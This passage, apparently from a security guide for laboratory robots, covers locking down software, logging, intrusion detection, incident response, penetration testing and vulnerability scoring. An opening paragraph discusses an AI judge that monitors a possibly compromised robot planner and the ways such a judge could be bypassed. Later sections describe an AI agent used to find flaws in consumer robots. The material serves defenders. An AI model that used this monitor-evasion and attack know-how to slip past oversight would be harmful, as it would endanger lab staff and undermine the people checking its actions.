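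The test also provides little evidence of how well the judge would catch MuTRAP, because the researchers inserted harmful steps into existing plans instead of taking plans from a compromised planner. In the robot demonstration, the robot followed a harmful plan and threw away a container of medicine. The method depends on the judge being trustworthy and having an accurate description of the room, so the judge should not share a soft prompt or a login with the planner. The judge also checks only the words of the plan, so it would miss a compromised policy that turned "put the cup on the table" into a violent swing.

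### How much of the robot to lock

The most secure choice is to let the robot run only software and models that someone has reviewed and signed. This is usually too slow for a robot in daily research use. If five people each make four changes a day, and each change takes ten minutes to review, sign and install, the group spends 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals, and somebody will probably ask to bypass the rule within a week.

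The other choice is to lock only the base software and the safety limits. The base includes the firmware, the operating system, the comparison script and the program that loads models. Researchers can change everything else, but their programs run in a restricted account or container that can't write to the base. If the base changes twice a month and each approval takes an hour, the lab spends two hours a month on approvals.

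This leaves more for an outsider to attack. With Chloe's login, they could replace a grasping program or a model and move the arm anywhere the safety controller allows. Under the full lock, the same login would not be enough to install anything. In both cases, the outsider could not raise the safety limits or hide in the operating system unless the base had a flaw.

Most laboratories should lock the base system and the limits, and have the robot return to its last approved code and settings at every restart. Researchers can still edit the code during the day. If an outsider multiplies the arm's gain by ten on Monday night, the change disappears when someone restarts the robot on Tuesday morning. The restart also erases any work that researchers forgot to save in Git.

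The full lock is worth the trouble when the code should not change anyway, as in a public demonstration, an unattended night run or a study with volunteers. The group can approve one version the day before and use it until the event ends.

Signature checks are less attractive when only the manufacturer can sign software. The weakness in Unitree's updates also lets owners examine and modify their own robots. If a robot accepted only software signed by Unitree, its owner might be unable to remove something like the hidden tunnel in the Go1. Buyers should look for a robot that checks signatures and lets the owner add a key.

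## Detecting an intrusion and returning a robot to service

If someone uses Chloe's stolen password to move the arm or change a research program, the laboratory needs to notice quickly and know how to return the robot to service safely.

### What to record and where to keep it

| Event | What to record | Where the record should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Account, time, address, success or failure | Robot, workstations and VPN server |
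| New programs on the robot network | Name, computer, topics used | A monitoring program on another computer |
| Commands | Command, values, robot's response | A computer between the workstation and the robot |
| Setting changes | Old value, new value, account | Robot and the daily comparison script |
| Outgoing connections | Address, port, time, amount of data | Firewall |
| Physical entry | Badge, door, time | Door system |

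An intruder with root access can delete any file on the robot, including its logs. The robot should therefore send each log entry immediately to a server in a separate zone. The robot's account on that server should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the server's administrator password should not work anywhere else. An intruder on the robot can then stop sending entries or send false ones, but can't erase those that have already arrived. If a running robot stops sending entries, someone should get an alert.

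Commands are best recorded on a separate computer from the one that sends them. In *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset*, Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues describe placing a trusted computer, which they call a middlebox, between the main computer and the robots at the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The middlebox passes on each command, waits for the response and logs both. It added about 2 milliseconds to the average response time, which hardly matters when an arm takes seconds to move. It does not need an internet connection, but it misses commands that reach a robot another way, such as over Bluetooth.

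The clocks also have to match. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that their pipetting robot's clock typically differed from their workstation's by about 25 seconds. A difference that large could easily lead an investigator to conclude that a command came before a login when it came after.

Command logs take up little space. At 500 bytes per entry, 10,000 commands a day come to 5 megabytes, or less than 2 gigabytes a year. A laboratory can therefore keep them for several years, in case it discovers an intrusion late.

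### Detection by rules

A rule-based detector compares each action with a list of what the laboratory allows. The best-documented example for research robots is Sarwat, which UBC developed for *self-driving laboratories*, robotic laboratories whose software chooses the next experiment. Wattoo (2023) reports that Sarwat detected 75% of the unsafe scenarios and added a 1.5% delay.

The fullest account of the tests seems to be *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024). The paper does not use the name Sarwat, but it reports the same detection rate and delay. Its authors also include the four people listed for Sarwat on *Cyber-Physical System, Security, Machine Learning*, a web page of the UBC group Systopia.

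RABIT keeps a record of the state of every device, such as whether a door is open and whether the arm is holding something. It handles each command in four steps:

1. It checks whether the rules allow the command in the current state. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed.
2. If the command moves an arm, it checks the target position for obstacles. An optional simulator checks the whole path.
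3. It lets the command run and works out what state the devices should now be in.
4. It asks the devices for their actual state, and raises an alarm if the two differ.

Eleven of the rules are general and four are for the Hein Lab, such as the rule that liquid can be added to a container only if it already holds a solid. The researchers took them from three months of recorded commands, existing experiment programs and conversations with the chemists.

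To test RABIT, a collaborator played a naive programmer and made 16 potentially harmful changes to experiment programs, such as deleting the command that opens a door. RABIT caught 8 of them. The researchers then improved it, and it caught 12, or 75%. The simulator raised this to 13, or 81%, but added about two seconds per check, mostly because of its graphical display. The table shows the results without the simulator:

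| Worst likely result | Changes made | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the platform or cheap objects | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

The 75% was measured on the same 16 changes that guided the improvements, so the original 50% may better indicate how RABIT would handle an unfamiliar mistake. Wattoo and colleagues also warn that neither number may hold in practice.

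RABIT raised no false alarms during testing. This is encouraging, but the researchers do not report how many harmless commands the tests included. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, they would have needed about 3,000 harmless commands without an alarm.

Nobody in these tests was trying to avoid detection. RABIT's checks ran inside the experiment programs, so an intruder who controlled the laboratory computer might send commands that bypassed the checks. Running the checks on a middlebox would make this harder. An intruder could also stay within the rules, for example by dispensing slightly too little of a chemical.

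Setting up RABIT took one Hein Lab researcher about three hours, plus about four hours of debugging with the developers. The researcher expected maintenance to be fairly simple after that, and recommended RABIT mainly for training new people and changing experiments.

### Detection by departure from normal behaviour

A laboratory can also record normal work and look for anything unusual, which doesn't require anyone to foresee every harmful action. Gujarati and colleagues treated robot commands like words in a sentence. Their three-command model estimates how likely each command is after the previous two, then combines the probabilities into a score called perplexity. For *N* predicted commands with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score is

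perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If four commands each have a probability of 0.5, the score is 2. If one instead has a probability of 0.01, the score rises to about 5.3. A high score means that the sequence is unusual, which does not necessarily make it malicious.

The researchers tested the method on 25 runs, three of which had ended in a collision between an arm and another device. The model caught all three, but also flagged 4 of the 22 normal runs. Versions that used sequences of two and four commands flagged 9 and 5 respectively. None of the runs was an attack. The method also divided the scores into a normal group and an abnormal group, so it would have flagged some runs even if nothing had gone wrong. A laboratory should instead set a fixed threshold based on its own normal runs.

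The model used the names of commands but not their values, so it would not distinguish "move to 10 centimetres" from "move to 8 centimetres", although the second might smash a vial into the table.

The robot's electricity use can reveal some of these differences. Gujarati and colleagues found that the current in an arm's joints changed with its path, its speed and the weight it carried. An intruder who faked the command log would also have to fake these measurements. Their experiment used readings from the robot's own software, so a laboratory worried about intruders should use a separate meter. Zhong, in *Collaborative robot true trajectories and pose estimations*, similarly argues for external motion sensors, because a compromised robot's internal sensors may be unreliable.

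*RTPS Attack Dataset Description* (2023) provides ROS 2 network data from attack scenarios, which can help developers test a detector. The laboratory still has to record its own normal traffic, because a camera robot and a pipetting robot communicate differently.

### Tampering that spoils results without visible damage

A robot can move safely and still produce false results. This is a particular danger in *wet laboratories*, which work with liquids, chemicals or biological samples. In *The Attack Surface of Wet Lab Automation*, Dalal, Oren and colleagues (2023) warn that an attacker could interfere with biological procedures, affect medical products or alter test results. They argue that the procedures need protection as well as the machines and software.

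*PCR Automation Threats and Mitigations* (Puzis, 2026) describes an attack on an open-source laboratory robot, carried out as a demonstration rather than maliciously against a working laboratory. PCR, the method behind many COVID-19 tests, makes many copies of a piece of genetic material so that a machine can detect it. The attack could make either more healthy samples test positive or more infected samples test negative.

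Several other changes would be just as hard to see, and a collision detector would miss all of them. The robot might reuse a pipette tip and carry genetic material into a sample that should contain none, heat a sample too briefly, or swap two sample labels.

AEGIS looks for errors in experiments run on the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot. A language model first checks the experiment's program against 22 rules, such as using a fresh tip between a PCR sample and the control. Setty and colleagues tested it on 13 programs with planted errors and 11 that were supposed to be correct. Two of those 11, taken from the manufacturer's tutorials and program library, wrongly reused tips. A faulty program is weak evidence of an intrusion, because people publish such mistakes by accident.

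AEGIS then monitors the pipette with a camera. In a small demonstration, it detected a missing tip in all five attempts. It detected an incomplete dose of coloured liquid in three of five attempts for each of two colours, but missed every incomplete dose of water, which was barely visible on camera. A slower setting, which sent every case to an AI model that interprets images, detected all the incomplete coloured doses and one of the five with water. The robot took about 13 seconds to pause, which is long enough to spoil a sample.

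A cheaper way to detect altered results is to include samples whose correct results are known to the lab but not available to the robot's software. If an intruder alters 10% of results at random, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one of 20 such samples will have an altered result. The lab should keep the list of correct results on a computer that the robot can't reach.

### False alarms when intrusions are rare

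A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands may sound very accurate. If a laboratory sends 10,000 commands a day, however, it will get

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day

or about 3,650 a year. At six minutes each, they take an hour a day to check. The Hein Lab recorded 128,785 commands in three months, or about 1,400 a day, so the same detector would give it one or two false alarms a day.

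Suppose that one intruder a year sends 20 harmful commands, and the detector catches 75% of them. The share of alarms that are real is then

15 / (15 + 3,650) = 0.4%

or about one in 244. Catching all 20 commands would raise the share only to 0.5%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 4%. When intrusions are rare, reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching a few more harmful commands.

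Too many alarms can leave a laboratory unprotected. Wattoo and colleagues visited another UBC laboratory that had stopped using its safety sensors over concerns about frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

Grouping alarms considerably reduces the work of reviewing them. The 15 real alarms would probably arrive within minutes of one another. If the ten daily false alarms were spread randomly over eight hours, six or more would fall in the same hour only about once in three months. The laboratory could therefore treat six or more alarms in an hour as urgent and review the others once a day. In practice, one new experiment may set off many false alarms together, so researchers should mark planned changes in the booking calendar.

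A second source of evidence can also reduce false alarms. If a command alarm counts as urgent only when a power meter also shows something unusual, and the meter does so for 1% of harmless commands, the ten urgent false alarms a day fall to one every ten days, provided the two kinds of false alarm are independent. Requiring both signals will miss some real intrusions, so an alarm about a dangerous movement should stop the robot without waiting for the meter.

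### What to do first

Suppose Chloe is in the room with her laptop closed when her account logs in to the arm's workstation from an unfamiliar address. A new program starts sending commands, and the arm moves. The laboratory should respond in this order:

1. **Make people safe.** Everyone moves out of the arm's reach. Nobody tries to rescue a sample.
2. **Stop the motion.** The nearest person presses the emergency stop. A stop command from the workstation is not enough, because the intruder may control that computer. An arm that stops while holding a dangerous chemical is still a hazard, so people should keep their distance until someone has made it safe.
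3. **Isolate the robot.** Ana unplugs the network cables of the robot and the workstation and blocks both on the Wi-Fi. She leaves the computers on, because switching them off would destroy evidence. If she can't keep the robot still any other way, she cuts the power and accepts the loss.
4. **Preserve memory, then disks.** Someone with training copies the memory first, because it changes every second. They then copy the disks or, more simply, remove them, lock them away and fit new ones.
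5. **Report.** Ana tells the university's security team and the head of the laboratory, who check whether any legal deadlines apply. A colleague should already have phoned the security team during step 3. Other groups that use the same network or model of robot need a warning too.
6. **Reinstall from a trusted copy.** This covers every computer the intruder could have changed, including the robot's firmware. The copy has to match an approved state from before the intrusion, because a recent backup may contain the intruder's program.
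7. **Replace keys and passwords.** Ana does this from a clean computer after reinstalling, since the intruder could otherwise steal the new ones. She replaces login passwords, Wi-Fi passwords, SROS2 keys, cluster tokens and the manufacturer's cloud account.
8. **Check calibration and safety limits.**
9. **Test at low speed.**

Before it reconnects the robot, the laboratory also has to close the route the intruder used. If nobody can find the route, the robot should stay on an isolated network.

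A group should practise the first three steps once a year, because people under stress tend to reach for the power switch or the keyboard.

### What evidence survives

| Place | What it may contain | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Running programs, network connections, recently typed commands | When the power goes off |
| Robot's disk | Installed programs, settings, local logs | When the intruder deletes it or someone reinstalls the system |
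| Log server, firewall and door system | Entries received before and during the intrusion | At the end of the storage period |

Some robot components keep their files only in memory, so switching them off can destroy the only copy of an intruder's program. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues simulated an attack on ROS 1 in which an attacker removed a program from the ROS master's list. To show what an investigator might recover, they copied the memory before and after the attack and searched both copies with a tool they had written.

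The removed program was still in memory. The tool also found that one of the program's network ports was waiting for new connections while an old connection on the same port was only half closed. The researchers took this combination as a sign that someone had removed the program. A separate tool recovered the commands typed on the machine and the time of each, including the command that started the attack.

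This is good evidence that memory can preserve useful traces, but the test was very simple, with one program sending data and one receiving it. The researchers warned that their method needed more work for larger systems. The attacker had also typed the command on the machine under investigation. An outsider who sent the same request from another computer would probably leave no typed command on the investigated machine, so the investigator would need the network logs.

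Copying the whole memory required root access and a driver built for the robot's operating system. The laboratory should prepare the driver and test it on each robot before an emergency, because installing unfamiliar software during one can overwrite evidence or crash the computer.

### Checking the robot before people use it again

Reinstalling the software does not undo changes to a separate motor controller or show that the arm is still accurate. Ana should first look for unfamiliar devices in the ports. She should then compare the calibration values and safety settings with the approved record, and have the arm touch several marked points to check its accuracy. The safety controller must also pass the test described earlier, in which it stops a movement that the main software allows.

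Gujarati and colleagues found that a robot arm drew current in almost the same pattern each time it repeated a movement. If a standard movement now draws a clearly different current from the one measured earlier, someone should find out why before the robot returns to work.

A pipetting robot also needs a volume check. SelectScience's *Ensuring reliable patient results*, a trade article about one company's product, describes a test in which the robot dispenses dye and an instrument calculates the volume from the colour. A laboratory user quoted in the article takes a robot out of use if its pipetting is inaccurate. People can put a plate or box of tips in the wrong place when they set the robot up again. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) notes that such errors can cause collisions or wrong transfers, and that a correct set-up depends on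 the user confirming it. A second person should check the set-up before the first run.

The first movements should be slow, with no tool, no sample and nobody within reach. If these go well, the next tests can use cardboard models in place of expensive equipment, as on UBC's small-scale *Robotic Arm Testbed*. The robot can then return to normal speed in stages, with extra logging for the first few weeks.

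### Deciding which data and models to trust

The laboratory first has to estimate when the intrusion began, which may be long before the alarm. Suppose the alarm came on 18 November, the first strange login was on 9 November, and the last independent check of the robot's files was on 2 November. The intruder might have got in before 9 November by another route, so the laboratory should treat everything from 2 to 18 November as suspect.

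| Data or model | What to do |
|---|---|
| Results from before 2 November, with a copy the intruder could not change | Keep them and use that copy |
| Results from before 2 November, stored only where the intruder could change them | Compare them with paper notes, instrument records or collaborators' copies |
| Results from 2 to 18 November | Set them aside until someone has repeated or independently confirmed them |
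| Model approved before 2 November, whose file still matches its signed record | Keep it |
| Model trained or adjusted on suspect results | Go back to an earlier version or retrain it without them |

Repeating every experiment may cost too much, but the laboratory can repeat a sample. If an intruder altered 5% of the results at random, repeating 59 randomly chosen experiments would have about a 95% chance of including at least one whose result was altered. An intruder with a purpose would choose which results to alter, so the laboratory should also repeat every experiment on which a main conclusion depends. If the repeats reveal tampering, the laboratory should exclude the remaining suspect results from the analysis.

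Self-driving laboratories have an additional problem because each result influences the next experiment. Setty and colleagues warn that bad data can build up through successive updates of the model. For example, a false result on 10 November might cause the software to rule out a promising material. The experiments it runs on 20 November, after the laboratory has cleaned the robot, may then be accurate but test the wrong materials. The laboratory can keep those measurements, but it should retrain the model without the suspect results and restart the selection of experiments from its state on 2 November.

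## Testing the laboratory and meeting legal and funding rules

Most of these protections can fail without anyone noticing. A firewall rule may contain a typing mistake, or somebody may have copied the key to the pendant cupboard. The laboratory therefore has to test them and decide which remaining weaknesses to repair first. It also has to find out which laws and grant conditions apply to it.

### Reviewing the configuration

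In a configuration review, a reviewer compares the laboratory's actual settings with the intended ones. They might check that Ben's home access to his notebooks ended on 30 November, that SROS2 is still set to "Enforce", and that every working badge belongs to a current member. No robot has to move and nobody sends hostile traffic, so this is the cheapest and safest test.

The reviewer should not be the person who chose the settings, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. Two people working separately can also estimate how much they have both missed. If one finds *a* problems, the other finds *b*, and *m* problems are on both lists, the estimated total is

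N = a · b / m

Suppose Ana finds 12 problems and Chloe finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20, and together they have found 16, so about four remain. The formula assumes that all problems are equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers will spot the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

Even when every setting is correct, a review can miss a fault inside a product, such as a key that the manufacturer built into every robot. It also misses machines that nobody recorded, so the laboratory needs to scan its own network addresses too.

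### Penetration tests around moving machines

In an authorised penetration test, a tester tries to break in as an outsider would. The tester can discover that several harmless-looking weaknesses add up to a serious one. For example, a student's password might open a workstation that stores a login key for the robot arm. A reviewer who checked the workstation and the arm separately could easily approve both.

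The head of the laboratory and the university's security team should give written permission for the test, listing the machines, dates, methods and phone numbers. They can't give permission to test the manufacturer's servers. The March 2026 paper *Cybersecurity AI*, which shares its short title with the earlier paper on the Unitree G1, shows how quickly a test of a robot can reach those servers. The researchers found login details inside a robot lawnmower, got into the manufacturer's server, and listed 267 connected robots to which they could have sent commands. A laboratory's tester should report such login details without trying them, because using them on someone else's server may be a crime.

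Moving machines need extra rules:

1. Try the attack in a simulator or on a spare computer first.
2. Cut the power to the motors before scanning a real robot or sending it malformed messages, like the one that crashed software on Maggi and colleagues' TurtleBot3.
3. If the robot has to move, remove its tool, set the lowest speed in the safety controller, and keep everyone outside the fence.
4. Give one person the emergency stop and no other task. Anyone present may end the test.
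5. Test one robot at a time, with others of the same model switched off.
6. Use a spare robot for tests that write firmware, because a failed attempt may leave it unusable.
7. Afterwards, delete the test accounts, restore the approved software, and repeat the calibration and safety checks.

Simulators are becoming more useful for the first step. In August 2026, VicOne (2026), a company that sells robot security products, released a free extension for Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator. Developers can use it to test whether a selected attack makes a model of their robot leave its task or permitted area. The simulation won't reveal weaknesses in hardware that nobody modelled, so the other precautions are still needed even after a good result.

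Even a skilled tester will miss things. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI models to examine ten pieces of networking software and confirmed 99 flaws. However, their system found only 33 (40%) of the 82 known flaws they used for comparison, and it did worst on mistakes in logic and design. The study examined software rather than a laboratory, but it shows that a search can find many flaws and still miss most of the known ones. An outsider with three months might therefore find a way into a laboratory that a tester couldn't enter in three days.

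### Rehearsing an intrusion

A rehearsal tests how people respond to an incident. At an agreed time, a colleague hands Ana a card that reads "the arm is moving by itself". The group then carries out its response with the arm unpowered, while someone notes how long each step takes. The group should also restore a robot's software onto a spare disk, because many people find out that a backup is incomplete only when they need it.

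Tests often reveal mundane problems, such as a security team phone number that goes to an answering machine on Saturdays, or a recovery key known only to someone who has graduated.

Everyone knows a rehearsal is coming, so the measured times are probably better than in a real emergency. The exercise also starts with somebody announcing the intrusion, so it doesn't test whether the group would have noticed one. A laboratory can partly test this by having a colleague, with the laboratory head's permission, make a harmless change without the usual approval, then counting the days until someone asks about it.

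A small group might review its settings twice a year and rehearse once a year. A penetration test costs more and is most worthwhile before a robot starts working near people or after a large change to the network.

### Ranking what the tests found

The tests usually produce more findings than anyone can repair in a week. The laboratory can compare them by how far away an outsider can be, how easy the attack is, and what could happen physically:

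| Score | Reach | Ease | Physical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the room | A specialist would have to work out a new method | Lost data or time |
| 2 | Same network or radio range | Someone could follow published instructions | Broken equipment or spoiled experiments |
| 3 | Anywhere on the internet | Ordinary tools are enough | Injury |

Multiplying the three scores gives a priority between 1 and 27. Dividing the priority by the hours of work gives a rough idea of which repair does the most good for the time spent. Here are five typical findings, with invented repair times:

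| Finding | Reach | Ease | Consequence | Priority | Hours to repair | Priority per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten router rule exposes an arm's ROS 1 master | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| A humanoid accepts Bluetooth set-up commands from strangers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| A training cluster runs jobs for anyone on campus | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| A teach pendant is switched on and has no password | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
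| An isolated robot accepts updates without a signature | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.1 |

The router rule comes first on either measure. The pendant moves from fourth place to second when repair time counts, because the repair only involves clearing a cupboard and fitting a lock. The unsigned updates come last because the laboratory can't add a signature check itself. The 40 hours cover choosing and setting up a different robot, but not its price.

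Dividing by repair time can push a dangerous weakness to the bottom of the list because it is slow to fix. Any finding with a physical consequence of 3 therefore needs temporary protection on the same day, even if the permanent repair has to wait. That could mean removing the humanoid's battery. For the unsigned updates, the laboratory will have to rely on the isolated network and a careful comparison of update files.

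The scores are judgements, so a priority of 12 doesn't mean exactly twice the danger of a 6. They also change. If a new tool lets an unskilled person carry out the Bluetooth attack, the attack's ease score rises to 3 and its priority to 18, the same as the router rule's.

A published flaw is also worth checking before anyone spends a day on it, because it may not be real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single source and found that an AI had made up 54 of them. The fake entries had still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had the highest possible severity score. A manufacturer's advisory or an independent test is better evidence than a database entry alone.

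### Why a standard severity score can understate physical harm

Many organisations instead sort their findings by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The router rule and the pendant would be missing from such a list because they are mistakes in one laboratory's set-up, whereas CVSS scores normally accompany published flaws in products.

CVSS has another problem with robots, which is easiest to see in its formula. In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw that affects only the vulnerable system is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

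Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A measure how far an attacker could read data, change data, or stop the system from working, respectively. Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four numbers represent the attacker's route (V), the difficulty of the attack (K), the permissions the attacker needs (P), and whether a user has to do something for the attack to work (U).

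Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet view a laboratory's old camera recordings without a login. Its impact is 3.6 and its exploitability 3.9, so it scores 7.5. Another flaw lets anyone on the robot's network raise an arm's speed limit. Its impact is also 3.6, but its exploitability is only 2.8 because the attacker has to be on the same network, so it scores 6.5. If the scorer considers a single setting a limited change, *I* falls to 0.22 and the score to 4.3, which counts as medium severity.

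The camera flaw ranks higher in both cases, although only the other flaw can break someone's wrist. The formula has no term for the arm's weight, its speed, or its distance from the nearest person, so a 60-gram robot and a 50-kilogram robot would get the same score for the same fault. Version 4.0, from 2023, has optional ratings for human safety, but the base score still excludes them.

Some roboticists have proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System as an alternative to CVSS. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), it dates from 2018 and covers safety, the robot's surroundings and later effects on physical systems. Alias Robotics also presents it as a way to account for safety. Most advisories still give only a CVSS score, so the laboratory usually has to judge the physical consequences itself.

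A high score can also overstate the danger to a particular laboratory. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes CVE-2026-8153, a flaw in the PolyScope 5 software on Universal Robots' robot arms. The flaw scores 9.8, but it works only if the owner has turned on one of the robot's network services and an attacker can reach its port. The attacker can then run programs with full system privileges without logging in. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. A laboratory with the service off can schedule the update for a convenient time, but one with the service open to the campus should turn it off immediately.

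### An AI agent and three consumer robots

Of the three scores, ease is the hardest to keep up to date, because AI tools can now supply some of the skill that an attacker lacks. The 2026 *Cybersecurity AI* paper provides the most direct evidence about robots. The researchers used CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, to examine three consumer products and reported 38 flaws:

| Robot | Flaws | Main findings |
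|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login; the same login details in every robot |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton for walking | 12 | Bluetooth connections without a login; owners' data open to strangers; unsigned updates |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | Motor commands without a login; no signature check on firmware |

The lawnmower is the closest to a laboratory robot, because it runs ROS 2.

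For each robot, the researchers gave the agent the product's name and no technical documents. The agent then looked for network and radio connections, searched them for weaknesses, and tried attacks. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a human operator who guided the assessment and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers. The team also included experienced specialists, including Olivier Laflamme, who found the UniBLEed flaws.

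The study is therefore good evidence that experts can work faster with an AI agent, but weak evidence that beginners can. To test that, researchers would have to give the agent to people without security training and compare them with a similar group using only ordinary tools.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. The researchers report that the work took about 7 hours with the agent, and estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours without it, nearly five times as long. They acknowledge that these times are approximate and did not come from a controlled comparison. They also write that finding such flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research. But a separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours with similar results, so "months" is hard to believe for that robot at least.

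The evidence for some of the 38 findings is weaker than for others. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton's flaws by reading its app's code, without a working attack, and they saw one data leak in the window cleaner's cloud service only once. They also rated the severity of all the flaws themselves. IOActive, which employs one of the researchers, writes that all 177 of the exoskeleton's Bluetooth commands worked without a login from up to 70 metres away. But in the paper, the researchers counted those commands by reading the app's code, and the 70-metre range is for the window cleaner's radio, based on a data sheet.

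Five of the eight researchers list Alias Robotics as their employer, and two more are its external collaborators. The company makes CAI and a defensive product called the Robot Immune System. An EU grant for a project of the same name partly funded the research. The paper concludes that robots need AI-based defences. IOActive sells robot security assessments. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the claim that the skill barrier has disappeared.

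Forescout's search supports a similar conclusion. According to Help Net Security, the automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The AI models cost at most about $2,300. But specialists had first written and refined 32 search rules, and testing confirmed only 99 of the 312 candidate flaws. A beginner might have struggled to tell the real flaws from the other 213.

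### What the December 2026 database counts

Laboratories can look up published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software in a free database opened on 2 December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier database in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, partly because they thought that publishing flaws makes manufacturers more willing to address them.

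Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the new database's first results, which cover data up to 16 November:

| Measure | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: an attack is possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: an attack over a network needs no login and no action by a user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: there is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
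| Robot records: the group sees a possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 weaknesses required physical access to the hardware. This low count does not justify weaker physical security, because the databases record faults in products, not lapses such as unlocked cupboards. The 79.1% figure is also less representative of robots than it seems, because it includes AI software and drones.

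The share of published flaws with a confirmed fix is probably more useful to a buyer. It was 90% for AI software and 49.8% for robots. Manufacturers may have repaired some of the flaws in the other 128 robot records without anyone confirming it, as may have happened with Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0. Even so, a laboratory can't assume that a published flaw in its robot has a fix.

None of these percentages describes the robots in use. Researchers examine robots they can afford, find interesting, or are paid to examine. If twenty people take apart a cheap robot dog and nobody opens an expensive laboratory arm, the dog will have many records and the arm none, even if the arm is less secure. The database also counts each flaw once, whether it affects ten robots or ten thousand.

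The number of recorded vulnerabilities depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the monthly number of new CVE entries doubled in 2026, but software is unlikely to have become twice as bad in a year. Some known flaws never get an entry. The researchers who tested the three consumer robots decided not to request CVE numbers because they considered the system ineffective, so an owner who searches only by CVE number may not find any of the 38 flaws.

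VicOne, which helped to build the database, sells security products to robot manufacturers and operators, so it benefits when robots look insecure. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but the community's own description on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, credits the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory with organising its event. This commercial connection matters most for the 81 records with possible safety effects, because the group used its own judgement to decide which records to count. The group stresses that it has not proved such attacks.

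### How often attackers take over research robots

People who work in robot security disagree about how worried a robot owner should be. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about cyber threats, calls for taking the risks "extremely seriously" and planning how to keep operating if a whole fleet has to go offline. IOActive argues that the knowledge needed to attack a robot is no longer a barrier. Both companies can cite many weaknesses and successful demonstrations.

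Public evidence of malicious takeovers of research robots is scarce. When the Universal Robots flaw became public, CISA had received no reports of attackers using it. The records for the LeRobot and Vision 60 flaws contain no reports of attacks either. IOActive's researchers infected the humanoid robots NAO and Pepper with ransomware in 2018, but only as a demonstration. IOActive also cites the death of a woman at an Alabama factory when an industrial robot restarted, which shows the physical danger of a moving robot but was an accident.

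Some counts don't separate attacks from reported weaknesses. VicOne said in 2026 that it had tracked more than 20 "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months, a total that could include very few attacks or none.

Unitree's statement about hackers and the Go1's management key comes closest to a claim of a real takeover, but the hackers it mentioned may have been only the researchers who found the key.

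The lack of reported takeovers is only moderately reassuring. Most laboratories keep few logs, and one that found an intruder might prefer not to announce it. Suppose each takeover has a 5% chance of becoming public. If ten had happened, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a hundred takeovers, it would be 0.6%. If 5% is roughly right, the lack of reports is good evidence against a large number of takeovers but poor evidence against a handful.

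Criminals have targeted other laboratory equipment, hijacking Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and stealing graphics cards from Princeton. Both crimes make money easily, but it is less obvious how to profit from someone else's robot arm, except by demanding a ransom. A laboratory that can protect only one thing this week should probably start with the robots if people work beside them, and with an exposed AI cluster if the robots are switched off.

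### European rules for manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and products that connect to a network. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors that sell in the EU, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act*. It does not bind a university that only buys and uses a robot. But if a research group starts selling a robot it has developed, the seller takes on the manufacturer's duties.

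Under the official text on EUR-Lex, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must give a first warning within 24 hours, but small companies face no fine for missing that deadline. Most other duties, including the basic security requirements, start on 11 December 2027. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the EU cybersecurity agency's reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026.

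A weakness triggers the 24-hour report only if it is known to have been exploited. Most flaws in the December database would probably not qualify, so a laboratory still has to look for advisories itself.

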